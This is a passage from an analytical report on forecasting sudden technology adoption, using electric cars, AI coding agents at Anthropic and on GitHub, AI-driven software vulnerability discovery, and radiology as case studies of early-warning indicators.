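Here x is the distance from the normal level, ε is a new random shock each day, and α is the fraction of today's distance that remains tomorrow. For a long series, α is also the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between one day's value and the next. Three-quarters of a shock is gone after two days if α is 0.5, and after about 13 days if α is 0.9. If α is 1, the system has no tendency to return to its normal level.

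Slower recovery also lets shocks pile up, so the variance grows:

variance of x = σ² / (1 − α²)

where σ² is the variance of the daily shocks. With α at 0.5, the variance is 1.33σ², and at 0.9 it is 5.26σ², about four times as large. Variance alone is a weak signal, because it also rises if the shocks themselves get bigger. Researchers therefore look for a rise in both measures.

### Interest in second-hand electric cars

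In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) applied this method to data from Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website. From the start of 2018 to July 2023, they measured the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars. About 94% of the adverts were for used cars.

Interest in electric cars jumped five times, twice after announcements about banning new petrol cars and three times after fuel shortages or price rises. The time a jump took to fade by 75% grew more than sixfold between the ban announcement of November 2020 and the fuel price rise of June 2022. Autocorrelation and variance also rose over the whole period, and both trends were statistically significant.

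The comparison between the jumps is less convincing because their causes lasted for different lengths of time. News of a ban that is ten years away soon drops out of the headlines, whereas fuel can stay expensive for weeks. Interest might therefore have faded more slowly in 2022 even if buyers were just as attached to petrol as before. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own peak controls for differences between events, but it controls only for the size of the reaction, not for how long its cause lasted.

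For cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000, the share of views began to climb steeply in December 2022, and autocorrelation had been rising since about mid-2021. If that rise was a real signal, it gave about 18 months' warning. But the researchers chose these price bands because they appeared to have tipped, and most of the trends in individual price bands were not statistically significant.

A simpler indicator could have given a longer warning. Sales of new electric cars rose abruptly in 2020, and many buyers took three-year leases. From March 2023 those cars reached the used market and prices fell. Boulton and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the rise in interest. Anyone who knew how long leases usually lasted could have predicted the extra supply almost three years ahead.

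In referee comments that the journal published with the paper, Lennart Baumgärtner objected that the researchers hadn't defined a tipping point for a social system, where adoption can grow exponentially for decades. He also doubted the significance tests, because each value of the indicators came from two years of data and a single spike therefore affected hundreds of consecutive values. The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to electric cars on this evidence.

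Boulton and colleagues replied by defining a tipping point as the level of adoption at which one more adopter eventually leads most of the rest to adopt. They argued that the car market could have one because production costs fall with volume and charging stations spread along with the cars. They accepted that five events were too few to test a trend in recovery times, and softened their claim that some price ranges had passed a tipping point.

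The definition answers part of the objection, but the study doesn't measure what the definition describes. The researchers didn't observe whether one buyer's choice led others to buy, and looking at an advert doesn't commit a person to anything. The doubt about significance also remains, because the researchers compared their results with randomly shuffled data, in which one day has no connection with the next. A stricter test would compare the results with simulated data in which shocks fade at a constant rate, and check how often the indicators rise as strongly by chance.

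Britain's new-car market had not switched to electric cars by the end of the study. Electric cars made up 16.5% of new sales in 2023 and a little over 18% in 2024. At that pace, the ratio of electric to other new-car sales would take more than five years to double. Boulton and colleagues note that an unusually fast recovery in total car sales after the pandemic held down the electric share in 2023.

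### Car sales in 32 countries

The University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* describes a larger study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, of actual car sales in 32 countries from 2016 to 2023. The world's fleet of electric and hybrid cars doubled every 1.5 years. Before the pandemic, the market share of conventional cars in Europe and China had begun to fluctuate more widely and more slowly, as the theory predicts. The researchers concluded that electric cars had passed a tipping point in both markets. They also cited other signs, including the growing choice of electric models and the shrinking choice of conventional ones.

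Sales are much better evidence than advert views, but the researchers looked for signals in markets whose later growth was known, so this was not a forecast. Global Tipping Points' *Improving passenger transport with the transition to electric vehicles* (2023) had already described Europe and Asia as appearing to have tipped, and North America as not. A proper test would be to publish a list of markets with and without the signal, then wait to see which ones changed.

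The United States shows that a market can grow quickly without having passed a tipping point. Electric-car sales there doubled every 1.7 years during the study period, not much slower than every 1.3 years in the European Union. The federal government withdrew its purchase incentives in 2025, and sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 28% lower than a year before, according to newmobility.news' *The point of no return*. Past a tipping point, sales should have kept rising without the incentives. Some buyers may have bought early to get the incentives, which would exaggerate the fall, but American growth evidently still depended on them.

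Europe and China haven't faced the same test. The university's announcement calls their shift irreversible, but Jean-Francois Mercure, one of the researchers, says only that it would be "quite hard to reverse" and urges governments to maintain or strengthen their policies so that costs keep falling.

### What could carry over to AI

Critical slowing down is the least promising of these methods for AI, because it needs a long data series and a slow approach to the tipping point. Boulton and colleagues calculated each value from two years of daily data. If the odds of AI adoption doubled every two months, the AI share could rise from 1% to almost 98% in those two years. Detecting an increase in autocorrelation from 0.7 to 0.8 with reasonable confidence takes about 350 daily observations before the change and another 350 after it.

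AI products also change too often for this method, which depends on use fluctuating around a fairly stable level. A new model or a better tool can suddenly raise that level. When use stays high after a release, an analyst can't easily tell whether people are slower to return to their old habits or have a better product. And a sudden improvement can cause a switch without this slowing happening first.

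An AI company could partly avoid this by creating its own shocks. It could give randomly chosen customers a free month of a tool for one kind of work, keep the model unchanged, and measure how much of the extra use remained afterwards. If it repeated the trial every quarter and the extra use lasted longer each time, firms would probably be getting less attached to the old way of working. The trials would take months instead of years, but outsiders would see the results only if the company published them.

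The expiring car leases suggest a simpler approach, which is to track when contracts end. Firms often have contracts with translation agencies, call centres and software suppliers, and the end of a contract is a natural time to switch to AI. If many contracts in a task category expire in the same quarter, adoption could jump then, even if AI had become good and cheap enough a year earlier. Public bodies publish the end dates of many of their contracts, so outsiders could collect some of these dates now.

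Curve-fitting can carry over to AI for forecasts a few months ahead if the product doesn't change much in that time. A new model may change both the growth rate and the level where adoption stops growing, and then even a curve that fit past adoption perfectly can predict the next quarter poorly.

Hazard models are the best candidate for predicting sudden AI adoption. They can use measurements that change every month, such as AI's success rate, the cost of checking its work and the share of programs with connectors. They also combine data from many task categories, so no single category needs a long history. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten events per predictor, so a model with those three measurements would need about 30 takeoffs. Golder and Tellis studied 31 products, with launch dates spread over decades. AI could produce that many takeoffs in a few years if researchers divided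 work into several hundred categories.

They would have to choose the categories before knowing which ones would take off, and keep recording those where AI use stayed low. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake of studying only successes. Takeoffs that share a cause also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If one new model sets off 20 takeoffs in the same month, the data contain only one example of a model causing takeoffs.

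## AI coding agents from 2024 to 2026: what the indicators showed

At least one company, Anthropic, has already gone from having humans write most of its code to having AI write most of it, so we can check what each indicator showed beforehand. The change came with *coding agents*, AI systems that read a project's files, edit and run the code, and keep correcting it until they judge the task finished. Before Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged (accepted) into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September it wrote over 90%, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026).

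### Dating the flip at Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't said when Claude's share of its code passed 50%. In January 2026, a spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). If it was 3% at the end of February 2025 and rose along a logistic curve to 80% eleven months later, its odds doubled about every seven weeks. On this estimate, the share took roughly five months to rise from 10% in late May 2025 to 50% in late October. Using 70% or 90% for January would shift the 50% date by about a month.

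The starting point depends on what counts as AI-written code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-generated Python functions. It estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was generating over 30% of the functions that US programmers put on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Nolan adds that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, when Anthropic's was probably still under 10%. Anthropic's engineers probably used AI at least as much as Microsoft's, so Anthropic's count probably left out snippets that people copied from chatbots or accepted as automatic completions. If those are included, AI's share may have passed 10% well before 2025.

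Claude's share of the code also rose without a matching fall in human output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% was 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, though some of that remainder may be unlabelled AI code. In Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey (Anthropic, 2025), respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Someone watching for a drop in human-written code or for job cuts could have missed the shift to mostly AI-written code.

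### Traces of agents on GitHub

For programming outside AI companies, the best public record comes from Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?* They examined about 128,000 GitHub projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits (saved changes) and 10 stars, which are other users' bookmarks. They looked for three kinds of trace:

- **Files.** Many projects contain standing instructions for an agent, in files with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Others mention such files in a list of things to keep out of the shared project.
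- **Commits.** Some agents sign their work as author or co-author.
- **Pull requests.** These are proposed changes that others can review before merging. Some agents give them recognisable labels or branch names.

The researchers checked about 400 examples of each kind by hand and found few clear false positives. Missed agents are a bigger problem, because programmers can turn off the signature or commit an agent's work themselves, and some agents never add one.

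In the April 2026 analysis, 15% of the older projects had agent files. Another 11 or 12% had signed commits or marked pull requests but no agent files, which gives the low estimate of 26%. The high estimate of 33% corrects for hidden use. Only about 65% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. The correction assumes that agent use is equally hard to see in projects without files, in which case the true number of those projects using agents is about one and a half times the visible number.

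A search for a single kind of trace would have missed much more. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025, but only 3.3% came from its own account. OpenAI's agent, Codex, opened over 800,000 pull requests but left only 843 identifiable commits, while Claude Code had about 5,000 pull requests.

These rates count any project with at least one signed commit, so they don't measure how much of the code agents wrote. Khosravani and Mockus came closer to measuring that by finding that, in projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, such commits rose from 1.6% of all commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Agents could therefore be present in a quarter of established projects while visibly writing only a small part of the code.

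### New projects as a leading indicator

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues applied the same rules to almost 13,000 projects created after 29 August 2025. They estimated that 72% to 76% used agents, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects. Among projects with any AI-assisted commits, the median share of such commits was close to 30% in new projects and 10% in older ones.

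New projects can adopt agents first because nobody has to fit an agent into existing code, tests and habits. The share of new projects that use agents is like the tractor sales figures from the 1930s, which changed faster than the stock of machines on farms. If new projects replace old ones as they close, the share of all projects that use agents will eventually be similar to the share among today's new projects.

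Replacement alone would raise the overall rate slowly, though. If new projects replaced 10% of the stock each year, 72% of them used agents, and no older project ever started, the rate would take seven years to rise from 26% to 50%. The speed depends mostly on whether older projects adopt agents, and many do. The low estimate for older projects rose from 22% on 21 February 2026 to 26% in early April. At that pace, the odds that an older project has traces of agents would double about every four months, and half of older projects would have them by October. Khosravani and Mockus likewise found that projects tend to add GitHub's Copilot either in their first week or after years of development.

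The 72% may also overstate how common agents are in new projects. To enter the sample, a project needed 100 commits within about seven months, and agents help people make commits quickly. For example, if half of all new projects used agents, and 30% of those projects reached 100 commits in time compared with 12% of the rest, agents would appear in 71% of the sample. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias.

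The new projects also have different purposes, and many are tools for AI agents. One prolific developer created more projects with agent traces than Microsoft did. Among the projects with agent use, Java appears in 3.1% of the older ones but only 0.7% of the new ones, so a firm with a large Java system may learn little from how people build new AI tools.

Comparing projects within one organisation removes some of these differences. Agent files appeared in 63% of Microsoft's 52 new projects and 31% of its 934 older ones. At Amazon, they appeared in 75% of 24 new projects and 17% of 415 older ones. The gap therefore isn't just a result of AI enthusiasts starting more projects, although the 100-commit rule could still inflate it.

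Hidden use has the opposite effect. Commits without any sign of an agent added a median of 29 lines in new projects and 10 in older ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly began to write so much more, and suspect that these commits include unlabelled AI work.

New projects are therefore a good sign of the direction of change, but they predict its final level poorly. A safety team could improve the indicator by sampling projects at a fixed age, such as one month, without requiring them to have many commits, and by comparing new and old projects of the same kind.

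### What an observer could have seen

The usual quality indicator for coding agents was SWE-bench, which gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. Most developers reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after trying to remove impossible tasks. In its launch announcements, Anthropic reported scores of 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

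| Date | Indicators and adoption |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 92% of developers in a GitHub survey use AI coding tools |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 49% on SWE-bench Verified |
| December 2024 | No configuration files for Claude in a snapshot of public projects |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 62%; Anthropic previews Claude Code |
| May 2025 | Several rival agents come out, including Codex and Google's Jules; adoption on GitHub speeds up |
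| August 2025 | Best SWE-bench Verified score is about 75%; Anthropic's staff use Claude in 59% of their work |
| October 2025 | 15–19% of GitHub projects show traces of agents; a search finds about 110,000 CLAUDE.md files |
| November 2025 | Anthropic cuts the list price of its Opus models by two-thirds |
| January 2026 | Anthropic says Claude writes 70–90% of its code |
| February 2026 | 22–29% of GitHub projects show traces of agents |
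| April 2026 | 26–33% of older projects and 72–76% of new ones show traces of agents |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's filing reports a 40% lower cost per task for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5 |

The October 2025 figures come from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). The last entry comes from *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

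The next table lists a simple alarm rule for each indicator and its lead time to late October 2025, when Claude's share of Anthropic's code is estimated to have passed half.

| Alarm rule | Date of alarm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Most developers use AI tools | 2023 | About 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified score passes 60% | February 2025 | 8 months |
| Anthropic releases a coding agent | February 2025 | 8 months |
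| Adoption on GitHub speeds up after agents come out | May 2025 | 5 months |
| List price falls by at least half | November 2025 | None |
| SWE-bench Verified score passes 80% | November 2025 | None |
| AI code is as good as human code | Mid-2026 | None; about 8 months late |

The benchmark score and the product release gave the most useful warnings, but the score's lead time depends on the threshold chosen for the alarm. A threshold of 49% would have given a year's warning, while 80% would have been too late. Nobody had a strong reason in 2024 to choose 60%, so its eight months of warning partly reflect hindsight. The release of Claude Code was easier to recognise as important because it let a model run code and fix its own errors instead of leaving programmers to copy text back and forth. People inside the company had an earlier sign. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Nolan that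 use "just immediately took off" when staff first tried it, around January 2025.

The 2023 survey was useless as an alarm because its 92% figure left almost no room for a later rise. Anthropic's staff survey would have been misleading for a different reason. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Five months later, Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Staff had handed over the writing of code but still directed and checked it.

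Anthropic's usage logs contained a better signal. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input in a session rose, on average, from about 10 to 21. But the company didn't publish the survey and these figures until December, after the estimated halfway date.

Prices gave no warning. Anthropic charged the same list price for every Sonnet model released in 2024 and 2025, and it made its large cut to Opus prices after the estimated halfway date. The cost of finished work may still have fallen earlier, since better models make fewer failed attempts. List prices also matter little to Anthropic, which runs its own models.

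Configuration files would have helped only someone who counted them continuously. Public GitHub data already showed faster adoption in spring 2025, but Robbes and colleagues did not publish their main study until 2026.

Two public indicators also slowed just as Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic. New adoption on GitHub grew more slowly from September to December 2025, then sped up sharply in January. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six percentage points in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark. OpenAI had examined the problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty, so a score of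 81% was already close to the highest that honest solutions could reach. An observer in November 2025 could easily have concluded that coding agents had peaked.

### Why Anthropic used code that staff judged worse

Many of Anthropic's employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. They were judging whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it, which is a higher standard than whether it works. Claude was already writing most of the company's code while many employees still considered that code worse.

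Delegating work to AI before it matches human quality can be reasonable if failures are easy to catch, because the cost-quality crossover can come first. In interviews, staff said they delegated work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction about 26% of the time in November 2025 and 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude model. Claude's share of the company's code therefore passed half at around the time it still failed about three-quarters of the most open-ended tasks.

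Unlike most firms, Anthropic also had a reason to accept worse code, because using Claude Code heavily helps it improve a product it sells. We can't tell how much this mattered.

In public projects, programmers seem to have kept agents' code at least as often as their own. Khosravani and Mockus found that people later reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones in the same projects. But people may give agents safer changes to make, and they may keep a commit even if it is hard to understand.

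AI can write most of the code without making most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The shift from people to AI is therefore clear for writing code but not for programming as a whole.

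Code review also had to change because engineers were merging eight times as much code. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it can merge. In a test on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. A safety team that planned only for more AI-written code would have missed that AI was also taking over part of the review.

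### Whether other firms will follow

In January 2026, Cherny expected most of the industry to reach similar figures "in the coming months". The public record doesn't show this yet. At the pace Khosravani and Mockus measured that winter, more than half of commits in adopting projects would have been attributed to AI by about September. But Amplifying put the share of public pull requests marked by agents at 32.5% in late September (*Agent Trends*, 2026), 21% in early November (*State of the Coding Agent Market*, 2026) and 17.8% on 1 December (update, 2026).

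These numbers are too erratic to show a trend. The last two samples each had nearly 2,000 pull requests, which keeps random error to about two percentage points, so changes in when or how the tracker sampled may explain some of the swing. The numbers also miss agent work that isn't marked as such, and Robbes and colleagues suspect that firms use agents more than open-source projects do because employers pay for them. But the McKinsey survey from mid-2026 also suggests that adoption was limited, since fewer than a third of respondents at technology companies said their organisation was scaling agents in software engineering.

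Anthropic's staff get new models before the public and can fix problems in the tool themselves. The company said in 2025 that its findings probably didn't generalise to other organisations. Even among organisations that publish code on GitHub, adoption varied widely in February 2026. Agent files appeared in all 48 projects of ioBroker, a home-automation platform, but in only 26% of Microsoft's projects, 10% of Google's and 2% of HashiCorp's, which makes software for managing servers. When organisations' switching points are this far apart, adoption should rise more slowly across the industry than inside one firm.

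In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs had verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. A lack of programming skill is therefore unlikely to hold back people who have not yet tried coding agents for long, though those who choose to try one may be unusually capable.

The way AI companies use coding agents seems to be a good guide to what other firms could do, but not to when they will do it. Claude probably began writing more than half of Anthropic's code in late October 2025, and more than a year later there is no clear sign that agents write most code elsewhere. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's figure in January 2026, so if other firms do follow, outsiders will have had at least ten months' warning.

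Safety teams may get less warning before agents spread to the next category of tasks, because firms that use coding agents already have the accounts, permissions and contracts they need to use agents for other work. Some of that work has begun to move to agents. Between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions.

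## Software flaw discovery and radiology: a surge and a slow adoption

An indicator can miss a surge or signal one that doesn't happen. The search for security flaws in software is a test for missed surges, because in 2026 it grew much faster than the main forecasts predicted. Radiology is a test for false alarms, because AI began to beat radiologists on some tasks in 2017, yet by 2025 American radiologists were in short supply and earned more than ever.

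### The surge in recorded flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Most publicly known vulnerabilities receive a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's count had passed 100,000. Computer Weekly put the 2025 total at 49,972.

Growth was fastest in the second half of the year. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. There were 15,074 in September, up from 4,537 a year earlier, according to US government figures that the security firm DefectDojo compiled for *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*.

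Microsoft's monthly security updates give the clearest view of the surge at a single organisation. A year before the counts below, Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month, and it credits AI for the increase. The counts come from Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (2026), *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (2026) and *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The last column is a rough estimate of the AI share, assuming that people still found 100 flaws a month and AI found the rest.

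| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| June | Nearly 200 | About 50% |
| July | 570 | 82% |
| August | 398 | 75% |
| September | 974 | 90% |
| October | Over 1,400 | 93% |
| November | 1,093 | 91% |

Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in all of 2020, the previous record year. By this estimate, AI began to find most of Microsoft's flaws around June. The discoveries came earlier, because a fix takes time to write and test. People may also have searched harder than before.

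The CVE totals are a worse guide to AI's share, because part of the early growth came from cataloguing known flaws. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that GitHub recorded 3,528 more vulnerabilities from January to April than in the same months of 2025, largely by giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. Cataloguing can't explain all of the later growth. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reported that in June, notable organisations disclosed roughly 3.5 times as many serious vulnerabilities as in any month before April. Epoch AI (2026), which published that figure, thinks AI almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but adds that more people may also have been looking.

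The number of flaws that attackers used grew more slowly than the number disclosed. Google counted 141 used flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. This is an annualized rise of about two-thirds, while disclosures more than doubled. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, put the share of AI-discovered flaws that attackers had used at about 1% in July. A safety team that measured danger by the number of new flaws would therefore have overestimated the growth in attacks.

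### Project Glasswing and the backlog of fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. After testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had found 22 for a version released shortly before.

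Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, for flaws and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early reports, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
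| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. These percentages understate how many reports eventually lead to a fix because newer reports have had less time to be fixed, just as a growing number of pilots makes conversion look low. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

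By November Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which were never reported. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, and notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include fixes that maintainers released without answering the report. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But the complaint about quality has some force, because more than 3,000 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers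 without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and the 94% figure doesn't cover those reports.

Microsoft could fix over 1,400 flaws in a month because it was repairing its own products with its own staff. Open-source maintainers, often unpaid, have to understand a stranger's report, decide whether it matters and write a repair. AI doesn't yet remove much of that work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from mid-2026 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The repairs seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. The six were unusually complex, so ordinary flaws may be easier to repair.

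Finding flaws and fixing them are therefore separate task categories for forecasting. An alarm for "software security" as a whole would have been right about finding flaws but premature about fixing them.

### Signs from 2024 and 2025

Several public results pointed towards the surge. The lead times below run from each result to June 2026, when AI is estimated to have begun finding most of Microsoft's flaws.

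| Date | Public sign | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | AI systems find 37% of planted flaws in the semifinal of a US government contest | 22 months |
| November 2024 | Google announces that its Big Sleep agent has found an unknown flaw in SQLite | 19 months |
| June 2025 | XBOW's AI system tops the US ranking on the bug-bounty site HackerOne | 12 months |
| July 2025 | curl's lead developer complains of worthless AI reports | Wrong direction |
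| August 2025 | AI systems find 77% of planted flaws in the contest's final, at about $152 per task | 10 months |
| Autumn 2025 | AI-assisted reports lead to about 50 fixes in curl | 8 months |
| January 2026 | The firm Aisle says its system found all 12 flaws in an OpenSSL security update | 5 months |
| February 2026 | Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 has found over 500 serious flaws | 4 months |

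The contest was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Between the semifinal and the final, the share of planted flaws that the systems repaired rose from 25% to 61%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest was probably the best early warning, because it measured both success and cost on the same kind of work, a year apart. The $152 was the cost per task, and not every task produced a flaw. But firms often pay outside researchers thousands of dollars for a serious flaw, so even several times that cost would have been cheap.

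The contest was less informative about how many flaws AI would find in practice, because the organisers had planted most of the flaws and were responsible for checking the answers. Its repair results were also more encouraging than later results in open source, where a maintainer has to accept each repair.

The AI agent Big Sleep found a real flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones, that existing tools had missed. That single find gave little indication of when such finds would become common. By August 2025, Google had announced a batch of 20 flaws.

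XBOW's results on HackerOne were a closer measure of routine use, because companies there decide whether each report is valid. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, of which companies had confirmed and resolved 132 by the time of its announcement. XBOW's staff checked the reports before submitting them. The ranking also rewards quantity, so first place didn't mean the system was a better researcher than the people ranked below it.

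Maintainers' accounts suggested the opposite. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Within three months he praised a long list of problems that a researcher had found with AI tools. Both accounts were accurate, because the first described the typical report, many of which were pasted from a chatbot without checking, while the second described what a skilled person could do with the best tools. In mid-2025, less than a year before the surge, an observer who tracked the average quality of AI reports would have concluded that AI was useless for this work.

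The best score on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding known flaws, also rose quickly, from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Intel 471 and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describe the last two signs in the table. These were the strongest signs, but both came from companies reporting on their own systems and gave only a few months' warning.

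### Forecasts that relied on past counts

Professional forecasters had access to all but the latest of these signs, but their central estimates were still far too low. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted 59,427 new CVEs for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the forecast's 90% interval as 30,012 to 117,673. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000 in June. The actual count passed that number in September.

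The wide interval was the most useful part of the forecast. If the pace of late October and early November holds, the year's total will be close to the interval's upper limit. A team that had planned only for the median would have prepared for about half that volume.

In May, Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, fitted a new model to daily counts since 2020. It predicted 5,736 CVEs for September, but the actual number was more than two and a half times as high. The earlier totals showed no sign of a surge. The 20,293 CVEs from January to April put the year on course for about 61,000, almost exactly FIRST's original median. In the article that presented the new forecast, Gamblin correctly wrote that AI-assisted searches would probably become a significant source of CVEs in the second half of 2026, but the model had no way to take this into account.

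Public credits to AI companies for finding flaws gave no warning either. In April, VulnCheck found only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers and one that named Glasswing. Finders conventionally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the software's owner can fix it, which is why Anthropic itself describes public disclosures as a lagging indicator. The companies that owned the software knew about the flaws months before the public did.

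### The prediction about radiologists

Radiologists interpret X-rays, mammograms and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Strong test results soon followed. In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford announced CheXNet, which detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In 2020 McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Google's system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on mammograms. Regulators approved products quickly too. In a 2025 *Works in Progress* article, Deena Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, over three-quarters of all the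 medical AI it had cleared.

Radiologists' use of AI grew slowly. Zanardo and colleagues surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology in 2024, and 48% of the 572 respondents used AI in their practice, up from 20% in 2018. At that pace, the odds of use double about every three years. The true level may be lower, since radiologists interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. These respondents used AI as an aid, so the share of finished readings done by AI was far below 48%.

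Jobs and pay rose, contrary to the prediction. Mousa reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, that vacancy rates had never been higher, and that average pay was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real increase was closer to 10%. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used AI widely but employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

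### What held radiology back

**Liability.** Regulators cleared most of the products as aids for a doctor who still examines the image and signs the report. In the crossover formula, the cost of checking is then almost as high as the cost of the human work, so AI can't be cheaper however accurate it is. Using AI could also increase a doctor's legal risk. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73% did when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

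American insurers pay for a doctor's reading of a scan, and in most cases they pay nothing extra if the hospital uses AI. Extra payment mattered for an older technology, computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms and reached the US market in 1998. Its use rose quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay extra for it, and by 2008 it was used on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues later examined more than 600,000 mammograms and found that it hadn't made radiologists more accurate. Payment was enough to spread a tool with no measurable benefit, so an observer who watched only quality would have missed the rise.

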